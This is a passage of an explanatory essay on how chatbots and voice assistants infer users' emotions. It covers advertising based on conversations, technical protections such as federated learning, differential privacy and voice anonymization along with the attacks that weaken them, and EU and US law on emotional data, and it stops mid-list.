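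Hitzig argues that people told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She warns that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways that "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones wouldn't, because the company was building a business that gave it strong incentives to override its own rules. She points out that Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and that both promises eroded under pressure from advertising. She would prefer that profits from business customers subsidize free access, or that an independent body have binding power over how conversations are used for advertising.

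Hitzig's argument is a forecast, and the evidence since February is mixed. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* noted in launch week that OpenAI already planned to "expand responsibly" into sensitive subjects. OpenAI has since opened some medical and financial conversations to advertising, as Hitzig might have predicted, but it has also excluded grief and loneliness more explicitly than before. Her claim about manipulation is harder to assess, because if the tools to understand it don't exist, neither she nor OpenAI can know how large the danger is.

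OpenAI says its advertisements are labelled, separate from the text, and don't influence what ChatGPT says. When Anthropic's television commercials showed chatbots interrupting personal conversations with sales pitches, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would never run advertisements in that way.

The e-book experiment supports this reply. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, they did only slightly better than on the search page. An advertisement for soup bowls below Ruth's recipe is much more like that neutral listing than like a chatbot arguing for the bowls, so there is little reason to expect it to have the effect of a sales talk.

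The reply depends on the answers staying independent of advertising, which outsiders can't easily check. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this objection and doubts that advertisers will remain content with ads confined to a labelled box. They have a reason to want more. Alex Yip of AppsFlyer, an advertising analytics company, told AdExchanger that people may ignore a paid placement if the model has already told them the best options and prices.

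OpenAI's plans also make the boundary less clear. Its January announcement said that users might soon be able to question an advertisement directly before deciding to buy. If a chatbot answers those questions on the advertiser's behalf, it is selling to the user, and the relevant result from the e-book study is closer to 55.5% than to 26.8%. OpenAI could reply that the user opens such a conversation deliberately and knows who is paying for it. That defence is fair for someone comparing holiday cottages, but weaker for Ruth if the chatbot can use what she wrote on Thursday night. The announcement doesn't say whether that would be possible.

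### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an advertisement sells more when it is matched to a person's current emotion. Researchers could test this by extending the e-book study. Participants would report their mood and then shop with a persuasive chatbot. The first group's chatbot would be given no information about them, the second group's would be given their interests, and the third group's would be given their interests and mood. The fourth group's would be given a randomly chosen stranger's mood, presented as the participant's own.

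Comparing a chatbot given the user's real mood with one given someone else's would isolate the value of knowing how the user feels, since both would have the same instructions. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about ten percentage points, and a university could afford a study of that size.

Labelled advertisements below an answer would need a far larger test, because few people buy anything from them. If 1% of viewers normally buy and matching the mood raises that to 1.2%, researchers would need about 43,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a company with its own advertising system could realistically run that test, and it would have a commercial reason to look for small effects. AdExchanger reported a launch price of $60 per thousand views for advertisements in ChatGPT. At that price, if mood matching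 raised sales by 10% and advertisers paid in proportion, the company would earn an extra $6 million for every billion views.

Sales alone wouldn't show exploitation. If lonely people order more from a meal service and are still pleased with it a month later, the advertisement may have helped them. Participants should therefore spend their own money, and researchers should record whether they noticed the tailoring, returned the product, or regretted the purchase a few weeks later. To test timing separately from wording, two more groups should see the same advertisement, one when participants report feeling low and the other at a random hour.

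Ethics boards would rightly object to researchers targeting people in severe distress, so an experiment would have to rely on everyday moods and cheap, refundable products. Its results might not apply to someone three weeks after a bereavement. Advertising companies' own records could provide some of the missing evidence. Their filters sometimes fail to keep advertisements out of sensitive conversations, and an auditor could compare what people bought after seeing those advertisements with what they bought after seeing advertisements in ordinary conversations. The comparison would be imperfect because people in distress also have different needs.

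If targeting people by their own mood sold no more than targeting them by someone else's, the danger would lie mainly in persuasion within the chatbot's answers, and hiding people's emotions from the chatbot would do little to protect them as shoppers. If it sold more, and buyers regretted their purchases more often, that would be evidence for Hitzig's fear, which is now lacking.

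## How well technical protections work

Engineers can discard the parts of Ruth's recording that a booking doesn't need, blur them or keep them on the device in her kitchen. How much this helps depends on whom Ruth wants to keep out. A thief who copies a company's recordings has to work out whose they are, but the company already knows which are Ruth's because she has an account. An advertiser may not care who she is, as long as the company shows its advertisement to people in her mood.

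### Keeping the recording on the device

The most direct protection is to transcribe a user's speech on the device, send only the words to the company and delete the audio. The company then can't run an emotion classifier on the user's voice, now or later, and anyone who breaks into its servers won't find recordings of it. The drawbacks fall mostly on the company, which has to fit a good transcriber into a cheap device and loses recordings it might have used to improve its software.

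The protection fails if the device sends something else, such as an emotion label it has computed ("sadness, 0.63"). The company would then learn Ruth's mood without receiving her voice, and she would struggle to notice because the company wrote the software. Typed messages are even harder to protect, because a chatbot on a company's servers can't answer a message it doesn't receive. Only a language model that runs entirely on her phone could keep the message from the company, and a model small enough for a phone would probably give worse answers.

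As a compromise, the device can turn the speech into an embedding and send only that. Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2019), in *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition*, point out that the embedding partly conceals what the person said but still reveals demographic traits. Alsenani and colleagues later found the same kind of leak in their split emotion model.

### Training a model to lose the speaker

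Adversarial training tries to remove such traits from the embedding. In Jaiswal and Mower Provost's version, one network turns speech into an embedding, and an emotion classifier reads it. A second classifier tries to tell the speaker's gender from the same embedding. The embedding network adjusts itself to make this quantity small:

L = L_emotion − λ · L_gender

Each L on the right measures one classifier's error, and λ sets the weight of the second. Because of the minus sign, the embedding network is penalized whenever the gender classifier succeeds. The gender classifier also keeps learning, so the network has to keep removing clues to gender.

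The researchers then trained a new attacker from scratch, using the finished embedding network and other recordings labelled by speaker gender. They tested this on four collections of speech, with an emotion model that used only sound to classify whether a speaker was calm or excited. When the emotion model had ordinary training, the attacker identified gender with an average recall of 65% to 70%. Adversarial training cut this to between 55% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The emotion model's score, on a task with three possible answers, fell only slightly, from 63% to 70% before adversarial training to 60% to 69% after.

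This trade-off is worthwhile, but the protection is incomplete. The gender classifier used in training was already doing no better than chance, yet a new attacker still did. A developer who tests only against the training classifier will therefore overestimate the protection. Raising λ to strengthen the protection didn't reliably help either. On one dataset, raising it from 0.75 to 1 improved the attacker's score from 55% to 59%.

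Removing gender also did little to hide whose recordings had gone into the model. An attacker could still tell whether a given speaker was in the training data, with a recall of 67% to 69%. That would matter if the recordings came from counselling sessions. When Jaiswal and Mower Provost penalized the network for revealing the speaker's identity rather than gender, recall fell to between 58% and 62%. The method protects the traits a developer thinks of in advance and deliberately preserves the emotion.

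### Sharing updates instead of recordings

Federated learning addresses a different problem, which is that companies usually train a model by collecting everyone's data in one place. Here the company sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. The server combines them:

new model = old model + Σ_k (n_k / n) · Δ_k

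where Δ_k is the change from phone k and n_k / n is that phone's share of all the recordings. The cost is extra work for the phones and a slower, more fragile training process.

Federated learning is a popular approach. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviewed 62 papers. Of the 33 that cited the exposure of recordings or other input as a concern, 19 used federated learning.

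But a phone calculates its changes to the model from the recordings, so the changes contain information about them. Suppose a very small model multiplies each feature of Ruth's voice by a weight, adds a constant and compares the result with the right answer. After training on one recording, the change to each weight is proportional to the model's error times the feature, and the change to the constant is proportional to the error alone. If Ruth's pitch is 0.2, her loudness is 0.7 and the error is 0.1, the changes are 0.02, 0.07 and 0.1. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third to recover her pitch and loudness.

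Real models are much larger, and a phone usually averages over many recordings, which makes each one harder to reconstruct. But an attacker may not need the recording itself. *VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Feng, Peri and Narayanan on attacks that infer speakers' traits from emotion models trained this way. If the server can access only the sum of many phones' changes, the company can learn less about each phone, but users have to trust that the company built it that way.

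Even if nothing leaks, the company ends up with a better emotion model, which it can run on Ruth the next time she speaks.

### Adding noise

Feng and colleagues' proposed defence was differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a result. A calculation M that involves some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

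Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Ruth's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. How well this protects her depends on the size of epsilon (ε). The table shows the most confident an attacker can become that Ruth's recordings helped to train a bereavement app, if the attacker thought there was an even chance before seeing the result and δ is zero.

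| ε | e^ε | Attacker's highest possible confidence that Ruth took part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

A company can truthfully advertise differential privacy while guaranteeing almost nothing. With ε at 8, the guarantee no longer rules out an attacker being nearly certain whether a particular person's data was included. That is an upper limit, and a real attacker may be much less successful.

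Engineers achieve a given ε by adding random noise. Suppose a company wants to publish the average mood of 1,000 users, each scored from −1 to 1. Ruth's score can shift the average by at most 2/1,000, or 0.002, and the standard method adds noise with an average size of 0.002/ε. With ε at 1, the noise would be too small to notice. The company still sees every raw score, so the noise protects Ruth only from people who see the published average.

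If Ruth doesn't trust the company, her phone can add the noise before it sends her score. One person's score can change by up to 2, so the average size of the noise is now 2/ε. With ε at 1, its average size would be 2, which would swamp her score of −0.6. Differential privacy can protect people in statistics about a crowd with little loss of accuracy, but it makes a fact about one person too inaccurate for a chatbot to use when it replies to her.

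It also doesn't hide what is true of people in general. If a model learns from strangers that slow speech with long pauses tends to mean sadness, it will label Ruth sad whether or not her own recordings were in the training data.

### Replacing the voice

Voice anonymization comes closest to what many people would want from a voice assistant. The company receives the user's request with the same words and mood, but in a different voice. A typical system separates the recording into its words, its pitch and a speaker embedding, which is a set of numbers representing the speaker's voice. Often it also extracts a set of numbers for the emotion. It then replaces the speaker embedding with that of an artificial voice or another person's voice and synthesizes new speech from the parts.

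The main public test of voice anonymization is the VoicePrivacy Challenge. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report on its third edition, held in 2024, which was the first to require systems to preserve emotion. Thirteen teams entered 36 systems. The attacker in the test is fairly strong because it has several recordings of each known speaker and a copy of the anonymization system. It anonymizes those recordings, trains a speaker matcher on a large amount of speech anonymized in the same way, and then tries to match other anonymized clips to the known speakers.

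Privacy is the matcher's equal error rate (EER), ideally 50%. Emotion is the unweighted average recall (UAR) of a classifier choosing among four emotions, so guessing gives 25%. For the words, a transcriber listens to the altered speech, and

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words actually spoken

If the transcriber hears "Cancel Saturday's table for you", one word in five is wrong and the rate is 20%.

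| Speech | EER (higher is more private) | Emotion recall | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.6% | 71% | 1.85% |
| Transcribed, then read out by a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 30.6% | 3.75% |
| A random mix of that method and voice conversion | 41.3% | 47% | 3.2% |
| Compressed into separate codes for voice, words and emotion | 40.4% | 60.8% | 3.2% |
| Blended from other speakers' sounds, with emotion added back | 34.5% | 61% | 2.4% |

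The first method hides the speaker almost perfectly because it reduces speech to text partway through, but this also removes the tone. The system with separate codes looks like the best compromise, though its makers broke a rule about preparing the attacker's training data, which may have weakened the attacker and made the result look better than it was. Among the systems that followed the rules, the best emotion recall was 47% at an EER above 40%, and 61% at an EER above 30%. All of these systems preserved the words well, so the trade-off is between protecting privacy and preserving emotion.

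The random mix deserves some suspicion because Ruth's protection would depend on which method the system randomly picked for each sentence. The system sends about 60% of clips through the synthetic reader and the rest through a type of conversion method that typically had an EER of 10% or less when used alone.

Sadness was the hardest emotion to preserve. Several systems, including the synthetic reader, almost never produced speech that the classifier recognized as sad. A service that needs to detect distress could not rely on these systems, though they might suit Ruth when she is only cancelling a restaurant booking.

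The trade-off exists because cues that convey emotion can also identify the speaker. Tomashenko and colleagues cite studies in which attackers recognized speakers from the timing of their speech and other cues unrelated to the sound of the voice. Ruth's slow pace and long pauses help make her sound sad, so a system that keeps them to preserve emotion also keeps a clue to her identity. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EASY*, try to separate emotion from identity one step at a time and report better results than all the baseline systems. That is progress, but the best challenge entries had also beaten the organizers' baselines.

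The test measured privacy on recordings of people reading audiobooks and emotion on recordings of ten actors, so it didn't measure how well any system hides the identity of a speaker who sounds upset.

### Stronger attackers

In 2025 the organizers invited teams to break seven of the anonymization systems. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report that the best attackers cut the EER by 25% to 44% compared with the standard attacker. A cut of that size would lower an EER of 40% to between 22% and 30%. The report on the 2024 challenge gives the new EERs for the top systems as at least 20% in one passage and below 20% in another. Either way, the systems lost much of their apparent protection, but speakers were still much harder to identify than from unaltered speech.

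According to *Listen to the Features* (2026), the 2026 edition uses the same three measures and still gives the attacker access to the anonymization system. But the new attacker has also been trained on a large collection of converted voices. *LiveAnon* (2026), which presents a system for live speech, therefore warns against comparing the new EERs directly with those from 2024. An EER means little unless the company quoting it also names the attacker, and last year's figure may already overstate the protection.

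### What an average score conceals

The EER describes a typical comparison, so it doesn't show how well Ruth's own voice is protected. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) tested 4,949 people who had read sentences aloud for a public collection. The attacker had to pick the right person from pools of 21 to 22,024 known speakers. The researchers combined two anonymization systems with three attackers and gave the attacker one, three or five clips of the unknown person, for 18 set-ups in total.

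Most people were almost never identified from one clip, but most were identified in all 55 attempts when the attacker had five. This is much better than the voice matcher with a fixed 1% false match rate could do in a large pool, because the attacker had more speech and took the closest match. However, the right person was always in the pool, and the attacker had to know that the five clips came from the same speaker. A service could make clips harder to link by storing each request without an account or session number. Ruth speaks to her assistant every day, so a service that keeps her requests together would soon have five clips that an attacker could use.

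How easily a disguised voice can be linked to its speaker depends largely on the set-up. The researchers ranked everyone in each of 18 set-ups and called roughly the top quarter easy to link. Only five people were easy to link in all 18, but 86.9% were easy to link in at least one, and 166 were always hard to link. A company therefore can't protect its users by excluding the few with distinctive voices, and it can't tell Ruth that her voice is safe.

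Tsaprazlis and colleagues raise a different objection to averages, arguing that an attacker who is usually unsure but occasionally certain does serious harm. They say testers should count how many people the attacker identifies while making almost no false matches. They attacked one of the challenge's baseline systems with 30 known clips per speaker. One attacker averaged the clips before comparing them with the disguised voice, while the other compared each clip separately and kept the best match. Their equal error rates (EERs) were nearly identical, at 36.3% and 35.1%. But at a threshold that allowed only one false match in 10,000, the attacker that averaged the clips found 0.18% of true matches, while the one that compared them separately found 18.8%.

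If each attacker ran many searches for Ruth among 100 candidates at that threshold, about 95% of the second attacker's matches would be right, compared with about 15% of the first's. With 200 known clips per speaker, the second attacker found 52.8% of true matches. An ordinary user could easily leave 200 recordings with a voice assistant.

### Traits and accents that survive

An attacker can also identify speakers from traits their voices suggest, such as gender. Rahman and colleagues still identified some celebrities this way after anonymization. Their attacker was weaker than the one in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, as it had no access to the anonymization system and was trained only on unaltered speech. Anonymization reduced its accuracy on gender from 99% to between 47% and 80%, depending on the system.

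The paper's error rates imply that the attacker identified 24% to 42% of people by comparing the inferred profiles with the celebrities' true traits. These figures are difficult to accept because finding the right person this way requires the software to get all four traits right. One system got the profession right only 26% of the time, yet its implied identification rate is 38%. Perhaps the calculation left out people whose profile matched nobody. The range of 18% to 29%, from comparing inferred profiles with each other, is safer to use.

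Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond EER*, tested five systems from a US intelligence research programme and measured how much their output revealed about a speaker's accent and sex. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to someone who has a trait than to someone who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For accent, unaltered speech scored 0.86 and the five systems ranged from 0.51 to 0.78. A system called SHADOW scored well on EER (45.4% in the main test), but its output still revealed sex almost perfectly (0.96) and accent fairly well (0.71). The classifier distinguished only three broad families of accent, so the study gives little evidence about finer differences, such as regional accents.

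Two other systems show the price of privacy at its most extreme:

| System | Clips matched to the right speaker at the first attempt | Word error rate | Accent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOXLET | 23% to 27% | 24% | 0.78 |
| PHORTRESS | about 1.5% | 70% | 0.51 |

VOXLET adds differential-privacy noise to the speech, but the paper doesn't give its ε, and the noise evidently left much of the information that identifies the speaker. PHORTRESS hid speakers' identities well, partly because it made their speech hard to understand. Its word error rate was 57% to 62% for native English speakers, 75% for native Hindi speakers and 82% for native Spanish speakers, all of them speaking English. People with Hindi or Spanish accents who used it to protect their privacy would be unable to book or cancel a table.

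Protection can also differ between men and women, and a single average would hide the difference. One system in the VoicePrivacy Challenge had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, and another had 24% for women and 37% for men.

### Hiding the inference itself

All these methods are meant to let a company keep inferring emotion while learning less about the speaker. Chowdhary and colleagues regard this as the central weakness of the field. Of the 62 papers they reviewed, 39 described the input, such as a recording or a video of a face, as sensitive. Only six discussed whether the inferred emotion was sensitive, and only two aimed to prevent the inference. About a third equated privacy with data security, although a mood score can do harm even if nobody steals it. Thirteen treated privacy as an obstacle to collecting enough data.

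A review of emotion recognition papers that mention ethics concludes that technical methods can address some concerns but not the main one, because people may object to the inference itself and to what an employer or a company does with it. The review's counts are a little unfair to engineers, since most people who write such papers want emotion recognition to work. But the design of the methods also supports the conclusion. The designers of federated learning, adversarial training and most voice anonymization consider these methods successful when a system can still identify the emotion.

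In one of the more thoughtful systems in the review, the designers asked drivers which data they were willing to share, then estimated their emotions from traffic, weather and similar information instead of their faces and voices. The drivers had a real choice about the input, but the car still estimated how they felt.

The best technical defense is to remove emotional cues before anyone can infer emotion from them. In one of the two exceptions that Chowdhary and colleagues praise, the developers added noise to speech so that emotion classifiers would fail. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (2025) reports that classifiers also failed consistently on recordings with altered pitch and tempo, which people can produce with ordinary phone apps.

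That result probably wouldn't hold against a determined company. The study didn't test more advanced attackers, leaving them to future work. The VoicePrivacy tests suggest that such an attacker could edit thousands of labelled recordings in the same way and train a new classifier on them.

A sturdier method already exists, though the challenge treated it as a failure. The system transcribes speech and reads the text out in a synthetic voice. Emotion recognition on its output scored 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining the classifier can't recover Ruth's tone, because none of it reaches the synthetic voice. Only her words can still reveal her emotions. If she wants to cancel a table without revealing that she is grieving, this method protects her almost completely and adds only a few transcription errors. If her device does the transcribing, it can skip the synthetic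 voice and send the text.

Removing emotional tone doesn't hide a feeling that the words themselves reveal. Ruth's message about laying two places at dinner has no tone to remove, and rewriting it to conceal her grief would defeat the purpose of sending it. Engineers can design the chatbot to delete its inferences after it replies, but Ruth can't tell from the outside whether a company has done this or only promised to. Deleting names isn't enough either, because redacted chats still reveal a great deal about their writers.

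### Provider, outside attacker and advertiser

The table compares the methods as a company would probably use them in a conversational agent. The provider is the company that runs the agent. The outside attacker has obtained data or a trained model without permission, and the advertiser pays the provider to reach people in a certain mood.

| Method | Against the provider | Against an outside attacker | Against an advertiser |
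|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing on the device | Strong for tone, none for words | Strong for the voice; the words can still leak | Hides tone, but the request itself can attract advertisements |
| Federated learning | Partial: recordings stay on the phone, but updates can leak | Partial: there are fewer recordings to steal | None: the finished model can label any user |
| Differential privacy | None, unless the phone adds the noise | Strong for published averages and trained models, if ε is small | None for a live conversation |
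| Adversarial training | Partial, if the phone does the processing | Partial, for the chosen traits only | None: it preserves emotion |
| Voice anonymization | Little, once the user has logged in | Moderate for one clip, weak for several from the same person | Little: most systems try to preserve emotion |
| Removing emotion from speech | Strong for tone if only text gets through, none for words | The same | The same |

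Technical protections work best against outside attackers, the threat most of their designers had in mind. They work worst against advertisers, because keeping a user's mood from influencing which ads are chosen would require hiding it from the provider.

Combining methods helps in some cases. A phone that transcribes speech, strips the account number from each request and adds noise to any statistics it reports would leave very little for a thief to steal. But the provider could then no longer recognize a regular user, remember her preferences or notice that she had sounded worse all week. A company that sells a personal assistant is unlikely to give up all of these abilities voluntarily, and some users wouldn't want it to.

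Existing technology could let Ruth cancel Saturday's reservation without anyone learning how she sounded, although a cancelled booking for two would still be a clue. But none of the methods in the table would keep the company that runs the chatbot from seeing the message she sent it at eleven that night.

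## Which rules govern emotional data in consumer products

No technical method stops the company behind Ruth's chatbot from reading what she types, so her protection depends on what the law lets the company do with it. EU law is stricter about emotion inferred from voice than from text, although inference from personal text is often more accurate. In the United States, an adult like Ruth has little specific protection for either kind of inference, because most of the new chatbot laws focus on children and self-harm.

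### Sadness in a voice

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning personal data that a technical process derives from someone's body or behaviour, including the voice. Software that listens to Ruth cancel her table and outputs "sadness, 0.63" fits this definition. The Act's preamble excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as noting only that she spoke quietly, and physical states such as pain and tiredness. A company could therefore avoid the rules by labelling the same flat voice "tired".

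Those rules took effect in stages, and a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the timetable on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the delay for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, as the package's most consequential change. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education and the duty to inform people kept their original dates.

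| Rule for emotion recognition | Start date | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duty to tell people that the system is operating | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties, such as risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

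For someone using a voice assistant at home, the duty to inform matters most at present. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), this duty falls on whoever deploys the system, with an exception for detecting crime. The Act therefore lets the assistant's maker infer Ruth's sadness as long as it tells her. Telling her is useful, since few people know what a recording can reveal, but the Act gives her no right to refuse the inference and keep the assistant.

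A language model that takes in audio directly may respond to a sad voice even if nobody designed it to recognize emotion. Its maker could argue that the word "purpose" in the definition excludes such a model. EPIC wanted a test based on effects for this reason.

Emotion inferred from words alone is outside the definition, because words aren't biometric data. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission applied the same limit to the ban at work and in education. On this reading, the ban stops an employer from using software to detect anger in its call-centre staff's voices, but not in their emails. The ban would apply if the software analysed their typing rhythm, because that is a behavioural characteristic. The article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data, so the EU's Court of Justice could still read the ban more broadly.

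### When an emotion becomes health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers Ruth's typed messages and any label a system attaches to them. A company needs a legal ground to process personal data. For ordinary data, it can sometimes rely on its own "legitimate interest" without asking her. For health data, it also needs an exception, and the realistic one for a consumer chatbot is explicit consent.

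Health data is personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals something about their health status. A label such as "probable depression" clearly meets this definition, but a single label of "sadness" probably doesn't, since healthy people are often sad. Many emotional labels fall between the two, and three rulings by the Court of Justice suggest that a good number of them should get the stricter protection.

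In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that data is sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. For example, the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, the court ruled that the protection for sensitive data applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. In 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even when the medicine needs no prescription and the customer might be buying it for someone else.

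On this reasoning, Ruth's question about the dose of her husband's sleeping tablets is very likely health data. Her message about laying two places at dinner is harder to classify, because grief isn't an illness. But if the company scored her mood every day, three months of low scores could reveal a good deal about her mental health, and a court might well treat them as health data. A false label of depression would get the same protection as a true one, so EPIC's complaints that emotion recognition is inaccurate and that it invades privacy don't conflict here.

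The 2023 ruling also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rule covers the whole set. Zaman and Hoque found personal health data in about a fifth of the ChatGPT conversations they examined, so companies might need explicit consent for nearly every long chat history. Regulators probably won't enforce the rule so literally.

The GDPR regulates voice data less strictly than the AI Act does. Biometric data is special category data only when a company uses it to identify someone, so a recording analysed only for mood gets no extra protection unless the result reveals something about health. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these are still under negotiation.

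### An advertisement below the recipe

OpenAI's European privacy policy relies on legitimate interest for generic advertising, which can be based on the current conversation. Legitimate interest isn't enough if the conversation contains health data, so excluding sensitive conversations from advertising also helps OpenAI comply with the GDPR. If the filter misses one, the resulting advertisement could break the law as well as the company's policy. Strictly speaking, the filter processes health data too, although a regulator would have little reason to punish that.

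The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, is stricter about the advertising it covers. It bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, even if the user consents. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores what users provide and spreads it to the public at their request, as Instagram does. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't spread to the public, so the ban probably doesn't apply to advertisements beside ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most small companies are also exempt.

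If Meta used European conversations with its chatbot the way it uses American ones, the DSA would stop it from choosing an Instagram advertisement because someone had told the chatbot about their depression. The DSA wouldn't clearly stop Meta from doing the same when someone said they were lonely, since loneliness is not in itself a fact about health.

The AI Act also prohibits AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or social or economic situation, but only where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Persuading a grieving widow to take out a ruinous loan might qualify as manipulation, but showing her a food advertisement late at night would not.

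The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 fits grief better. Under it, a court deciding whether a sales practice is aggressive considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment. Awareness is easy to show for a salesman who reads the death notices, but much harder for a meal service that knows nothing about Ruth, or for an advertising system that has learned only that people who write like her tend to click. A court would have to decide whether a pattern in a model counts as awareness.

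### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

The best-known European case against an emotional chatbot concerned much more basic rules. Replika, made by the American company Luka, offers users a virtual friend that Luka promoted as good for their emotional wellbeing. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender, but it didn't check their age. The Garante objected that children were receiving unsuitable replies, and that a product designed to affect people's moods could increase the risks for anyone still growing up or emotionally fragile.

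Luka couldn't easily defend the processing as part of its contract with users, because children can't enter into such a contract under Italian law. The Garante later suspended the block on condition that Luka made changes, but continued its investigation.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and announced the decision in May. It found that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal ground for processing users' data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no age checks although it claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the age checks Luka had since added were still deficient. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its AI.

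The Garante could act against Replika without proving that it had inferred anyone's emotions, because a company with no legal ground for processing what people confide breaks the law whatever it infers. This makes the GDPR useful against products that its drafters did not foresee, and the immediate block shows that a regulator can act quickly. However, the fine took more than two years, and a company can usually fix a missing legal ground by supplying one. With a proper notice, a valid ground and a working age check, Luka could go on collecting what lonely adults tell its chatbot.

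### Voiceprints and broken promises in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users' rights depend heavily on where they live. Illinois has the toughest law on voiceprints. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give notice and obtain a written release before collecting one. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or deliberate. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one award for repeated collection by the same method. Even so, a company that negligently violated the act in collecting voiceprints from 100,000 people could owe $100 million.

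The Act doesn't define a voiceprint, and a mood detector may or may not create one. In May 2026, voice professionals in Illinois filed nine related proposed class actions over the use of public recordings to develop AI. The allegations remain unproven. One question the suits raise, according to Yelovets in *When a voice becomes data*, is whether the data could identify a speaker.

The maker of Ruth's kitchen assistant could argue that it measures pitch and pauses only to estimate her mood, never to identify her. This defence would fail if the assistant also recognized members of the household by voice. It would be weaker if the company kept embeddings, since researchers have identified speakers even from embeddings designed for other tasks. It would be much stronger if the company deleted the audio at once and kept only "sadness, 0.63". The Illinois law therefore discourages companies from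 storing voices but does little to restrict the emotional label, and it does not cover typed messages.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. Deception is the easier charge to prove when a company breaks a promise, as the FTC alleged Cerebral did. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. But a company that openly tells users it will use their conversations to choose advertisements isn't deceiving them about that practice.

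The FTC would have to show three things to call emotional advertising unfair: that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. No published experiment has shown that matching advertisements to people's moods makes people buy more, let alone that it injures them, so a case based on emotional advertising alone would be difficult to win.

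In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and SpaceXAI, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science. The inquiry is mainly about the safety of children and teenagers, but the FTC also asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they use or share what people tell their chatbots. The companies must answer, but the orders don't accuse them of breaking the law.

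### The new state chatbot laws

State legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July. Many follow California's SB 243, which passed in 2025. According to JCOTS, typical provisions include reminders that the chatbot isn't human, procedures for users in crisis, and stricter rules for minors.

The focus on minors is partly a response to a White House executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. Ruth, who is 61, gets little protection beyond the reminders and crisis procedures. The rules may not cover her kitchen assistant at all, because California exempted smart speakers after industry representatives asked for changes, and several advocacy groups withdrew their support.

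Some legislators have tried to go further, with chatbot bills whose data rules range from collecting less data to banning the sale of chat logs or the use of what people type for advertising (Future of Privacy Forum, *Common Chatbot Provisions*, 2026). Limits on sharing logs for advertising often cover only minors (Gluck and Fryc, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). Utah's law restricts both sharing chat logs for advertising and showing advertisements inside conversations, but it applies only to mental health chatbots.

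California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026 and restricts the use of targeted advertising on children who use companion chatbots. An April version would have banned such advertising outright, including product placement in a chat (AI Law Wiki, *California SB 1119 AB 2023 Child Safety Chatbot 2026*, 2026). Operators must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Treating everyone as a minor would extend the protection to adults, but a company that earns money from targeted advertising has a strong reason to determine ages instead, which may mean collecting or inferring more about every user.

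Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) lists several other outcomes that matter for adults:

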